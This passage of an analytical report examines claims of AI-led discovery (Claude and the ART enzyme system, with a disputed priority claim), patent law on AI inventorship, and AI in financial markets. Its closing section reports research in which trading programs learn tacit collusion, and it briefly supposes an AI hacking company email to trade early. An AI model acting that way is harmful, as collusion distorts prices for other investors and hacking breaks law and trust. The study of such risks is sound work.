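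Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats, and it occurs in unusually large bacteriophages. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Experiments led by people showed that cells make short RNA molecules from the row, as they do with CRISPR, which uses them to guide an enzyme to the DNA it cuts. But ART has no CRISPR-associated genes nearby, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long instead of about 30. The team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

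#### The claim from Copenhagen

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team identified the same sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published them (elDiarioAR, *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

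He sees two possible explanations. Information about his work might have reached Claude through training, or Anthropic's scientists might have known more beforehand and steered the search more than their announcement suggests. He thinks the second is more likely, but told CNN that he cannot show that Anthropic deliberately took anything. Anthropic did not reply to CNN's request for comment.

The dispute is easier to judge if we separate the contributions.

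| Contribution | Who appears to have made it | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the sequences first | Mestre's team, in 2022 | Dated files and thesis drafts |
| Deciding to search these enzymes and their neighbours | Anthropic's scientists | The full instructions, with earlier drafts |
| Cutting the list to 20 candidates | Claude | Complete logs, and any filters people supplied |
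| Noticing the repeats | Claude, unless it had learned of them in training | A search of the training data for Mestre's material |
| Laboratory experiments | Anthropic's scientists | Laboratory notebooks |

If Mestre's files support his account, his team found the system first. Claude could still have found it independently, because separate groups often reach the same result. Amodei said on X that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. An independent rediscovery would be almost as strong evidence of Claude's ability as a first discovery. The co-scientist's test similarly used a question that Penadés had already answered.

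In the logs, Claude's agent compared the sequences with CRISPR. Mestre says they are nothing like CRISPR and classes them as retrons, systems that make DNA from an RNA template. This difference is a weak reason to doubt that Claude had learned from his work in training, because a model could have learned the pattern without his interpretation. A better test would repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared anything. If that model also found the repeats, his files were not necessary to find them.

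Human expertise clearly helped. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and the lead author, Peter Yoon, used to work for Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The team knew which enzymes were worth searching and which clue to follow. Running the same search with instructions from a biologist outside this field would show how much that knowledge mattered.

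Claude probably noticed the repeats by itself, during a search that experts had designed well. Amodei's phrase "Claude-led" is a fair description of the 21 hours of searching, but too generous for the whole project, which so far consists of an unexplained pattern and some early experiments.

### How much faster thinking speeds up a project

Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If it took two months, and working out what ART does took another two years, the whole project would take 26 months. Finishing the search in a day would shorten the project to just over 24 months, a reduction of about 8%.

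The general rule is known in computing as Amdahl's law. If experiments take a share *e* of a project's time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*e* + (1 − *e*) ÷ *s*)

If experiments take 60% of a project's time and everything else becomes 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.004), or about 1.7. It would still be about 1.7 if everything else took no time at all.

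The result changes if the experiments change too. Suppose people spend 40 weeks of a 100-week project thinking and writing, and the other 60 running twelve five-week experiments one after another. AI cuts the thinking and writing to 0.4 weeks.

| What happens to the experiments | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, one after another | 60.4 weeks | 1.7 times |
| Better choices make six of them unnecessary | 30.4 weeks | 3.3 times |
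| All twelve, in three rounds of four at once | 15.4 weeks | 6.5 times |
| Only six, in two rounds of three at once | 10.4 weeks | 9.6 times |
| All twelve at once | 5.4 weeks | 18.5 times |

Running all twelve experiments at once works only if none depends on the result of another. The laboratory also needs twelve sets of equipment and still pays for every experiment. Better thinking saves both time and money by ruling out some experiments before anyone runs them. Neither method shortens a single long experiment. If a trial has to follow patients for five years to see whether they survive, running a thousand such trials in parallel will also take five years.

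### The argument over returns to intelligence

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei asks how much extra intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. He accepts that intelligence faces similar limits in science, including slow experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and the laws of physics.

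He nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His main reason is that much of the progress comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR and genome sequencing, that give biologists new tools. Small groups made many of these discoveries, often years after they became possible, so he thinks far more talent could produce them at least ten times as fast. He also expects intelligence to loosen the other limits over time. For example, clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs have weak effects that only large trials can detect, and the benefit of a much more effective drug would be clear sooner.

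In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues give a reason to expect less. They measure research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers, and find that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy. By the time of the paper, keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

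These figures are compatible with Amodei's forecast, at least in theory. Suppose research gets harder with each discovery rather than with the passage of time, and that the 13-year figure is a fair guide to biology. If research effort jumped tenfold and then stayed level, progress would start at ten times the old rate and slow to the old rate after about 17 years. By then, science would have advanced as far as it would have in about 43 years at the old rate. Fitting 50 years of progress into ten would take roughly 25 times the effort. A data centre could easily supply that much more thinking, but not the extra laboratories.

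In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the bottleneck is the time scientists need to understand new work, find its errors and build on it. They observe that the number of papers has grown enormously while progress has stayed level or slowed. They compare speeding up research with AI to adding lanes to a road when a toll booth is causing the queue. AI could lengthen the queue by producing more papers. It could also keep scientists using a poor theory by making its predictions accurate enough that nobody looks for a better one.

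Amodei and his critics disagree about whether intelligence can replace the scarce inputs to research. He assumes that it can, given time, because a better thinker needs fewer experiments and invents faster ways to run them. His critics think research will still need about as many experiments and as much human understanding as it does now, so extra thinking soon stops helping.

In protein design, success on 14 of 15 targets suggests that good predictions can already replace a lot of trial and error. But AlphaFold worked so well because the field has decades of carefully collected data on protein structures. Scientists have nothing comparable for most diseases, and there the evidence better fits the view that progress will be slower.

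### How to judge a claimed discovery

An assessor should first find out what people already knew. A search of published papers would have missed Mestre's work, so the assessor should also search theses and conference talks and ask specialists what their colleagues are working on. If the system has read private material, its developer should disclose that.

The next check is whether anybody wrote down a prediction before the experiment. A system that sees the data first can nearly always find an explanation that fits. Researchers can do this properly for ART, because the two interpretations suggest different experiments. If ART works like CRISPR, its short RNAs should guide something to matching DNA, and changing the RNA should change the target. If Mestre is right that ART is a retron, the enzyme should make DNA copies from an RNA template. Both sides could publish their expected results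 now, along with what would prove them wrong.

A different laboratory should then repeat the experiment with its own materials. Suppose again that a test passes 5% of wrong ideas, and that it also passes 80% of right ones. If 20 of a system's 1,000 ideas are right, about 16 right ideas and 49 wrong ones pass, so three out of four apparent discoveries are false. After an independent repeat, about 13 right ideas and two or three wrong ones remain. But if the second laboratory uses the same faulty method, it may repeat the error. For example, rerunning the A-Lab's analysis software would have produced the same misreadings.

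Practical use takes the longest to test and needs its own evidence. Patents on AI-designed products don't provide it, because examiners don't determine whether a drug helps patients. To prove useful, ripasudil would have to slow sight loss in people with macular degeneration, and rentosertib would have to keep outperforming a placebo in a larger and longer trial. Many findings in basic biology are true and important without having a practical use, but their discoverers should not announce them as treatments. ART is at an earlier stage than either drug. Its discoverers have found a pattern and shown that cells copy it into RNA, but they still have to learn what it does before anyone can say whether it could edit a gene.

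## Judging inventions and patents

Patents are less useful than they seem for testing whether a machine can invent, even though patent offices decide whether somebody has invented something. Only people can be named as inventors on a patent, and examiners compare an invention with what an ordinary engineer would have thought of, not with what the best one would.

### Law and practice in late 2026

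No major patent office accepts an AI system as an inventor, but people can patent what they invent with its help. *AI And Inventorship In The U.S* (2026), a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the United States has no separate standard for such inventions. According to Novak Druce Carroll's *AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026), applicants generally don't have to tell the US patent office that they used AI unless it affects whether they are entitled to the patent. Patent records therefore can't show how much AI contributes to inventions.

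The existing numbers are easy to misread as counts of inventions made by AI. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) covers an annual worldwide count of AI patents. These are patents on AI technology, such as a faster way to train a model, and people may have invented all of them.

American examiners already have more applications than they can handle. *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, puts the backlog at about 838,000 unexamined applications in January 2025 and 756,000 in August 2026. The patent office has tried to reduce it by giving examiners more applications to review, less training and more AI search tools. But the average wait for a final decision rose by 11% over the same period, and 7.6% of examiners now leave each year, compared with 2.9% in 2020. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach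 its goal of under 599,000 unexamined applications before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

So far AI mostly helps patent examiners find and read documents. One pilot programme lists up to ten earlier documents that might be relevant to an application (Mondaq, *USPTO’s AI-Based Search Tools Send Warning To Patent Applicants*). Another tool has summarised more than 100,000 applications (FedScoop, *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says*). At an April 2026 briefing, officials said that ordinary examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, and that people would keep making the decisions (Mondaq, *USPTO Plans For AI Implementation*).

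### How an examiner tests an invention

US law requires a patentable invention to be useful, new, non-obvious and adequately described, according to Dickinson Wright's *Using AI To Innovate* (2026). Most other countries have similar requirements, and many call non-obviousness the "inventive step". US law also excludes abstract ideas and laws of nature, so nobody could patent a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The British patent office recently refused an application for a neural network that recommends media by emotion. Marks & Clerk's *AI Patents Post-Emotional Perception* (2026) explains that such a system must solve a technical problem, and that pleasing the listener doesn't count as one.

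One example of how the requirements work is a food container that Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, says his AI system DABUS invented without him. The container's wall has a fractal profile, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The wall is equally thick everywhere, so each pit on the outside is a bulge on the inside. Two containers lock together when the bulges of one fit the pits of the other, and they separate when the walls flex.

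Thaler applied for patents on the container in 18 jurisdictions, and most offices refused because of the named inventor, without examining the invention. The Indian Patent Office (2026) also examined the container, and refused the application on 15 April.

The container's usefulness was easy to show. People can make it and keep food in it, and the order lists no objection on this ground. Usefulness is harder to show in biology. ART, the enzyme system that Claude found, would have trouble meeting this requirement because nobody yet knows what the system does.

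To test novelty, an examiner looks for a single earlier patent, article or product that has every feature of the claim, the sentence that defines what the patent would cover. The Indian office objected on novelty in 2021 and cited three earlier patent documents. Thaler then cut his 20 claims to nine. In its final order, the office accepted that the closest document, a German one, had neither a fractal surface nor a flexible wall. The container was therefore new, but novelty is an easy test to pass, because any trivial change to an old product makes it new.

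The inventive step decided the case, and the office took it in stages.

1. It described the person skilled in the field, in this case a packaging engineer with ordinary knowledge and experience.
2. It listed what such an engineer already knew, including matching bumps and hollows, flanges, grooves and flexible plastic walls.
3. It chose the closest earlier design, the German cylindrical container with curved surfaces that lock together.
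4. It identified the differences, which were the fractal shape and the flexible wall.
5. It defined the problem that those differences solve. Thaler said it was to make containers easier to join and separate. The office said it was only to find another surface shape that lets them join.
6. It asked whether the engineer would have reached the container by combining the German design with the other two documents, and decided that this would have been routine.

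The fifth stage mattered most. The office defined the problem modestly, as finding another shape, because Thaler gave no data showing that a fractal wall works better than an ordinary one. Almost any shape is an obvious answer to that problem. He could have moulded a fractal and a ribbed container from the same plastic, then measured the force needed to join and separate each one and how many times it survived being joined and separated. A surprisingly good result for the fractal wall would have supported his version of the problem.

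The office's reasoning is vulnerable to hindsight, a common weakness in patent cases. One of the three documents describes small projections on the resin lining of a can, which protect the can from dents and have nothing to do with joining containers. An examiner who has already seen the invention can easily pick out documents that lead to it, but an engineer starting in 2018 would not have known which three to read. I still expect most examiners would reach the same conclusion, because the German containers already locked together by the shape of their walls.

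The last requirement is disclosure, which means the application has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it without much further experiment. The examiner looks for anything the claims cover but the description doesn't explain. If Thaler had claimed every possible fractal wall, he would have had to explain how to make more than one kind. The office objected to unclear claims in 2021, but its final refusal was not based on the description. This requirement could be a bigger obstacle when an AI system proposes a thousand molecules but no way to make them.

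South Africa granted a patent on the same container. Its patent office only checks that the applicant has filled in the right forms, as The Conversation explains, so the grant is no evidence that the container is inventive. Before counting a patent as a success, an assessor should find out what the granting office examined.

### Who can be the inventor

Courts and patent offices have considered Thaler's applications for years, and nearly all have given the same answer.

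| Date | Who decided | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit | An inventor must be a human being |
| December 2023 | UK Supreme Court | DABUS is not a person and cannot be an inventor |
| January 2025 | Japan's IP High Court | Only inventions made by people qualify for patents |
| June 2025 | Swiss Federal Administrative Court | DABUS cannot be the inventor, but Thaler can |
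| March 2026 | Japan's Supreme Court | Thaler's appeal fails, so the 2025 ruling is final |
| April 2026 | Indian Patent Office | DABUS cannot be the inventor, and the container is obvious |

In the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the judges relied on the wording of the Patent Act, which calls inventors "individuals". They did not decide what happens when a person invents something with AI's help. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In Japan, the IP High Court (2025) left the question of protecting AI inventions to lawmakers, and SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre, hopes that they will settle it. Thaler has appealed against the Indian refusal, and the Delhi High Court took up the case in July, as reported by Thyagarajan, in *Can AI be considered inventor under patent law?*

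The US Patent Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when the AI generates ideas. The test for inventorship is conception, meaning a person must have had a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

In February 2024, the office had instead asked whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. It borrowed that test from the rules for joint inventors and later withdrew it on the grounds that AI can't be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025), writing on a patent-law blog, argue that the law hasn't changed and that the new leadership simply wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

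According to lawyers at Crowell & Moring, an engineer who designs a device and asks AI to model its performance has probably conceived the device, but somebody who gives AI a broad objective and adopts its solution may not have conceived anything. The lawyers warn that neither example is an automatic rule.

On 2 April 2026, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a patent is invalid if it names the wrong inventors and nobody can correct the error. The patent in that case left out a human inventor whom the owner could not find. Mondaq's *Who Invented That?* points out that the problem would be worse if AI had conceived the whole invention, because the owner would have nobody to add.

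### Whether the machine did the inventing

None of these rulings settles whether DABUS can invent, because a court can decide that DABUS is not a person without knowing how it works. The UK judges stressed that they were not deciding whether an advance made by an autonomous machine could be patented, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

Thaler says he contributed nothing to the conception of the container, but SpicyIP's *The Inventor is still Human* (2026) reports that the Swiss court thought he had contributed by training the system, giving it data and receiving its output. In Germany, he could proceed with wording that names him as the person who "prompted" DABUS to create the invention. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* reports that he objects to that description. Britain's High Court wouldn't let him name himself at all, because he had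 already said he believed DABUS was the inventor.

The dispute would be easier to judge if records showed who decided to work on containers, how many other ideas DABUS produced, and who picked this one. If DABUS produced a hundred thousand ideas and Thaler chose two, he did much of the work. Thaler's own account is the main evidence that DABUS worked alone, and he has spent years on test cases that depend on it.

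The law also gives companies a reason to play down what their machines do. A company may exaggerate its AI's role to attract investors, but it has to show human conception when it applies for a US patent. An AI that conceived all its inventions without human help could therefore have no US patents, because an honest owner could not patent them.

### What happens if everything becomes obvious

Ryan Abbott, the law professor behind the DABUS test cases, described a different problem in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019). The imaginary skilled person has whatever tools people in the field ordinarily use. Once most packaging engineers work with AI, an examiner should ask what would be obvious to an engineer who has it. The standard rises as engineers adopt better systems. If ordinary engineers eventually had a superhuman system, they could get almost any invention by asking for it, leaving little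 to patent.

Abbott suggested testing whether a standard machine could easily reproduce the invention. An examiner could give a widely used model the three documents from the container case and ask it 100 times for new ways to make containers lock together. If 40 of the answers included a fractal wall, the container would look obvious. If none did, Thaler would have a stronger argument that it was not obvious.

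The result would depend heavily on the question. Asking about patterns that repeat at different scales would reveal the answer, while asking for a thousand ideas might produce a fractal wall by luck. The examiner would also need a model whose training ended before Thaler's application became public, since a later one might repeat the idea from its training data.

One reply to Abbott's argument is that only tools a skilled person would ordinarily have count. The model behind OpenAI's October mathematics results was unreleased, so a skilled person would not have had it. A company with a better private system could still patent inventions that public systems can't produce, at least until those systems catch up.

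Another reply is that suggesting an invention is easier than knowing it will work. In chemistry and biology, examiners ask whether a skilled person would have reasonably expected success. If a machine lists 1,000 possible drugs and a laboratory has to test them all to find the one that works, that drug may not have been obvious even though it was on the list. This reply gets weaker as predictions improve. If the machine puts the right drug first nine times out of ten, the laboratory is only confirming an expected result.

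US law also forbids examiners to reject an invention because of how it was made. This protects inventors who use AI, but it does not address Abbott's argument, which is about the tools the skilled person has.

One could also accept Abbott's conclusion and not mind it. Patents exist partly to reward expensive inventing, so if inventing becomes cheap, society needs fewer of them. That seems right for containers, but it is much less convincing for drugs, where trials cost far more than thinking of the molecule. If AI makes the molecule obvious, a company may be unable to get the patent that would have paid for the trials. Governments could offer other rewards, and many already do, such as a period in which rivals may not rely on the company's trial data.

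Patent offices have barely begun to consider whether the hypothetical skilled person used to judge obviousness should have access to AI. The Indian office assumed no such access, reasoning that a test based on a skilled person presupposes a human inventor. SpicyIP objects that this could make it harder to recognise that some skilled people now use AI to develop inventions. Mondaq's *AI And Patentability* already lists a "rising bar for non-obviousness" among the challenges for company lawyers.

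A patent shows at most that an examiner thought the invention was beyond an ordinary practitioner. A thousand patents would show that an AI system had met that standard a thousand times, which is useful but is not evidence that it is better than the best inventors. The standard may also rise if ordinary engineers get better tools. The same invention could then pass in 2026 and fail in 2036, so grant rates from different decades are hard to compare.

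### Machine-written text as earlier work

AI can also block patents by describing inventions before anyone applies to patent them. Suppose that in 2017 a program had posted a million descriptions of drinking vessels online, and one described a flexible cup with a fractal wall that locks onto its neighbours. Thaler's container would then have lacked novelty, even if nobody had read that description or made the cup.

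The text counts as prior art only if it was available to the public before the filing date, and it destroys novelty only if it would let a skilled person make the invention. A random list of features usually won't do that. But a short description can be enough for a simple mechanical object, and a capable model could write useful instructions for more complicated ones. When judging obviousness, US examiners can also rely on whatever a document teaches, even if it doesn't give full instructions.

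AI search makes it more likely that someone will find the one relevant page among a million, which nobody would have found until recently. It compares meanings, so it can match two documents that share few words. According to Mondaq's article on the US search tools, examiners will probably find more relevant documents and spend less time on each application. The article adds that applicants may need more rounds of argument and more appeals, so they might not get a decision any sooner.

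A company that doesn't want to pay for a patent can publish the idea to stop rivals from patenting it. AI makes it easy to publish every variation as well. Human inventors would then get fewer patents without having become worse at inventing, so patent counts would become a less reliable way to compare people with machines.

### What AI has invented

The best evidence of AI invention from 2025 comes from results that have been put to use. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in which language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up an important part of Gemini's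 training software by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

These are inventions in the ordinary sense, and even a small percentage improvement is worth a lot at Google's scale, though the figures are the company's own. People chose the problems and wrote the tests, so AlphaEvolve could check every attempt quickly, much as Lean allows in mathematics. A container would have been much harder, because somebody has to mould it and pull it apart to test it. Claude's protein designs, which bound to 14 of 15 targets, are similar evidence from a field where tests are slower.

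There is less evidence about how well AI writes patent applications. Language models are well suited to the work, since an application describes the invention at length and then restates it in broader and narrower claims. But an application can read well and still describe an invention that doesn't work. Language models can quickly write many plausible examples of experiments that nobody has done. US rules allow such examples, provided applicants don't present them as real results, and examiners have no laboratory to test them in.

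Since applicants don't have to declare which tools they used, nobody can count machine-written applications. The American backlog fell by about 10% between January 2025 and August 2026, but this is weak evidence against a flood of them, because examiners were also working through more applications. Only 756 companies filing 1,000 extra applications each would double the backlog. Filing fees make this less tempting than flooding arXiv, which charges nothing, but AI reduces what applicants spend on lawyers.

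#### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Nobody should use the most striking figures on AI and patents, which come from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper released in late 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT. He reported that a large American company had given its 1,018 scientists an AI tool for finding new materials, starting at different times for different randomly chosen groups. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and the company filed 39% more patents.

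In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the research itself, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. Two prominent MIT economists had praised the paper, which looked like ideal evidence because the company had supposedly assigned the tool at random. The scientists who got it first should therefore have been no better than the rest.

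MIT's statement means that this paper is not evidence for or against the claim that AI increases patenting, and any later estimate that relies on its figures has the same problem. Patent applications usually become public after 18 months, so anybody could have looked for a 39% rise if the paper had named the company. An assessor should be wary of a claim about patents that gives no patent numbers and doesn't name the company.

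### Measuring what an invention is worth

Most patents are worth very little and a few are worth a great deal, so researchers have looked for better measures than counting them.

| Measure | What it captures | How a prolific machine could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Willingness to pay for filing | File many small variations |
| Grants | Approval by an examiner | Choose narrow claims, or an office that checks only the forms |
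| Citations | Later patents that refer to this one | File follow-ups that cite the original |
| Stock-market reaction | What investors think the patent is worth to its owner | Receive hundreds of patents on the same day |
| Text | Whether the wording was new and others later adopted it | Use unusual wording, then repeat it in later patents |
| Products in use | Whether anybody wants the result | Hard to fake, though marketing can help |

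Citations are the traditional measure, but they have much the same weaknesses for patents as for research papers. A patent in a crowded field can receive many citations without being important.

In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) used share prices to value patents. They measured how a company's shares moved relative to the market in the few days after it received a patent. Because prices also move for many other reasons, they estimated how much of the movement the patent was likely to explain, then adjusted for investors having already expected the grant.

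Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives one patent, and the method attributes a 0.05% rise in the company's share price, or $5 million in market value, to the patent. If investors had already thought the grant was 50% likely, the share price already included half of the patent's value, so the whole patent is worth about $10 million.

This method gives an answer within days. It measures a patent's value to its owner, which may come from blocking a rival, and it doesn't work for companies without traded shares, which include many AI start-ups. It also works poorly with mass filing. If a company receives 200 patents on one day, the method divides the gain equally among them and can't identify the good ones.

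Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, compared the words in patents. On their measure, an important patent differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, so they divide its similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones. A patent with a similarity of 0.30 to later patents and 0.10 to earlier ones, for example, scores 3, while a patent that resembles both equally scores 1. This works for patents that predate modern citations, but it requires years of later patents. It also assumes that people choose their own words. If most applicants use the same few language models, their patents may resemble one another without sharing any ideas.

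#### A thousand applications against fifty

In a hypothetical example, an AI system files 1,000 patent applications at $15,000 each, and six of them support products worth $10 million each. A human team files 50 applications at the same cost per application, and two of them support products worth $200 million each.

| | AI system | Human team |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 50 |
| Filing cost | $15 million | $0.75 million |
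| Successful products | 6 | 2 |
| Successes per 100 applications | 0.6 | 4 |
| Value of the products | $60 million | $400 million |
| Net value | $45 million | $399.25 million |

The machine files 20 times as many applications as the team and produces three times as many successful products, but the team produces almost nine times as much net value. Cheaper drafting would hardly help, because even free applications would raise the machine's net value only to $60 million. To match the team, the machine would need better ideas or far more of them. At the same success rate, it would have to file nearly 9,000 applications.

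That might be possible for a machine, so the example doesn't prove that people are the better inventors. The team's result also depends on two products. If each of its applications had a 4% chance of success, there was about a 13% chance that none would succeed and the team would lose $750,000. An assessor would want several years of results from both sides before drawing a conclusion. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing and selling the products, which could be much larger than the cost of filing.

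### Why a good inventor might not file

A patent lasts about 20 years, and in return the owner has to publish how the invention works. A secret can last longer, but it protects nothing once a rival works it out. The choice depends largely on whether the product reveals how the invention works. Anybody can buy a fractal container and copy its shape, so its inventor would want a patent. The owner of a program that assigns jobs inside a data centre may prefer to keep it secret, since rivals can't buy a copy to study.

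Suppose a new manufacturing process saves its owner $20 million a year. If the owner patents it, rivals read the patent and find a legal way around it in three years, so the advantage is worth $60 million. If the owner keeps it secret and nobody works it out for ten years, the advantage is worth $200 million.

A very capable AI system would strengthen the case for keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them. Its owner might replace an invention with a better one before a patent examiner had looked at the first. Rivals with their own AI could read a published patent and design around it in days. In the United States, a patent on something the AI conceived alone could also turn out to be invalid, because the law requires a human inventor.

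A small number of patents is therefore weak evidence that a system can't invent, especially if its owner works on software or manufacturing processes. It is stronger evidence for drugs, because a company has to tell regulators what is in a drug and rivals can analyse it once it is on sale. A company that claimed to have invented twenty drugs with AI would need to explain why it hadn't applied for any patents.

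Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse for having nothing to show, so an assessor shouldn't give a company credit for inventions that nobody outside has seen. Useful secrets tend to have visible effects. A company with a much better manufacturing process should be able to undercut its rivals and still make money, or offer a product they can't match. If it does neither for several years, its secret inventions probably aren't worth much.

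## What profiting from financial markets requires

A trader makes money by knowing something that prices don't yet reflect, or by doing something other traders will pay for. Thousands of well-paid people already compete to do both. Even a trader better than all of them can bet only a limited amount on a forecast, because large orders move the price.

### Why prices are hard to beat

The efficient-market hypothesis, for which the economist Eugene Fama is best known, holds that a stock's price immediately reflects all available information, according to Knowledge at Wharton. If a drug company's shares trade at $50 and news arrives that makes them worth $60, the first traders to read it will buy at any price below $60. Their buying pushes the price up to $60, so someone who reads the news an hour later can't profit from it.

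Prices can be wrong under the efficient-market hypothesis, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction of the error. Arbital's test of efficiency uses the same criterion.

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that prices can't reflect all available information when that information costs money to gather. If they did, a firm that spent $1 million studying the drug company would do no better than an investor who had studied nothing. Firms would stop paying for research, and new information would no longer reach prices. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a market settles at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, and those traders can earn enough from the remaining errors to cover the cost of finding them.

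An AI that made research cheaper would change this balance. If studying the drug company cost $10,000 instead of $1 million, more firms would do it, until trading on the remaining pricing errors earned only enough to cover the $10,000. The first owner of such a system could make a lot of money. Once everybody had it, prices would be more accurate and its users would earn very little from it.

### Who pays for a trader's success

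In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), William Sharpe explained why active investors can't all beat the market. The average actively managed dollar earns the same return as the average passively managed dollar before costs, and a lower return after costs.

For example, if index funds hold $400 billion of a $1,000 billion market, active investors hold the other $600 billion. When the market rises by 10%, or $100 billion, the index funds earn $40 billion. The active investors together must earn the other $60 billion, which is also 10%. If they spend 1% on research and trading, they keep 9%.

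One active investor can still do much better. If a trader with $10 billion earns 30%, or $3 billion, the extra $2 billion comes from the other active investors, who share the remaining $57 billion and earn about 9.7% before costs.

Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that Sharpe assumed a market that never changes. Companies issue shares and buy them back, and index providers change which stocks their indexes include. Index funds therefore have to trade too, and active investors as a group can profit from those trades. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, which sells active management, but he is right about the assumption. His correction means active investors as a group can earn somewhat more than Sharpe's argument allows, but a superior trader would still take most of its excess return from other investors.

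### Five sources of trading profit

The legal column gives the general position in the United States and most other large markets.

| Source of profit | What superior intelligence adds | Legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasts | Finds patterns and causes that others miss | Yes |
| Faster reaction | Designs quicker programs, though hardware and distance set a limit | Yes |
| Private information | Works out unpublished facts from many small clues | Yes, if it comes from the trader's own research. Trading on leaked company secrets is illegal |
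| Supplying liquidity | Sets better prices and spots customers who know more | Yes |
| Influence over prices or events | Persuades managers, or deceives other traders | Buying a stake and arguing for changes is legal. False rumours, fake orders and sabotage are illegal |

Supplying liquidity means standing ready to trade when other people want to. A market maker might offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, earning two cents when one customer sells and another buys. It loses money when a customer knows something it doesn't, so better forecasts also help market makers.

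Liquidity is most valuable when another investor is forced to sell. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) describes the near-collapse of Situational Awareness, a $45 billion fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had built on bets about AI. The fund lost 67% in July 2026 and had to sell most of its public shares to repay its banks. Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought them at a discount. Citadel's equities fund gained 14.2% that month, although other trades may account for much of the gain. The purchase required billions of dollars at short notice, which an AI wouldn't have on its own, however capable it was.

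An assessor should find out how an AI made its profit. A system that broke into companies' email and read their financial results early could beat every fund on Wall Street, but its profit would be evidence of hacking ability and little evidence that it understood markets.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Traders can also profit by competing less. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which a few traders have private information about an asset's value. Other traders place random orders, and the price responds to the total of all orders. The informed traders have to be cautious, because a large order reveals what they know.

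Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with programs that learn by trial and error. Yang (2025) identifies the method as Q-learning, in which a program estimates how profitable each possible action is and updates the estimate after every trade. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they learned to earn more than traders competing with one another would.

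A simplified version shows why restraint is profitable. Two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its current price. For every 1,000 shares they buy in total, the price they both pay rises by one cent.

| | Shares bought | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 each | 67 cents | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 25,000 each | 50 cents | $12,500 each |
| One breaks ranks | 37,500 and 25,000 | 62.5 cents | $14,063 and $9,375 |

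Collusion usually needs an agreement or a threat, because each trader would earn more by abandoning it. Dou and colleagues named two ways in which trading programs collude without an agreement. The first is a threat of punishment. The programs trade cautiously while the price is calm, but a sharp move suggests that somebody has traded too much, so they trade aggressively for a while. This response makes abandoning the collusion no longer worthwhile.

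The second way is biased learning. When an aggressive order loses money through bad luck, the program lowers its estimate of that action's profit and seldom tries it again. It therefore never corrects the estimate, even though the action is profitable on average. If all the programs develop this bias, they all trade cautiously and earn more. These higher profits come from poor learning, so high profits are not always a sign of intelligence.

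In the example, the price moves only 50 cents toward its true value when the traders hold back, compared with 67 cents when they compete. Other investors then trade at less accurate prices. Competition law mostly applies to agreements between people, so it may not cover programs that reach the same result separately.

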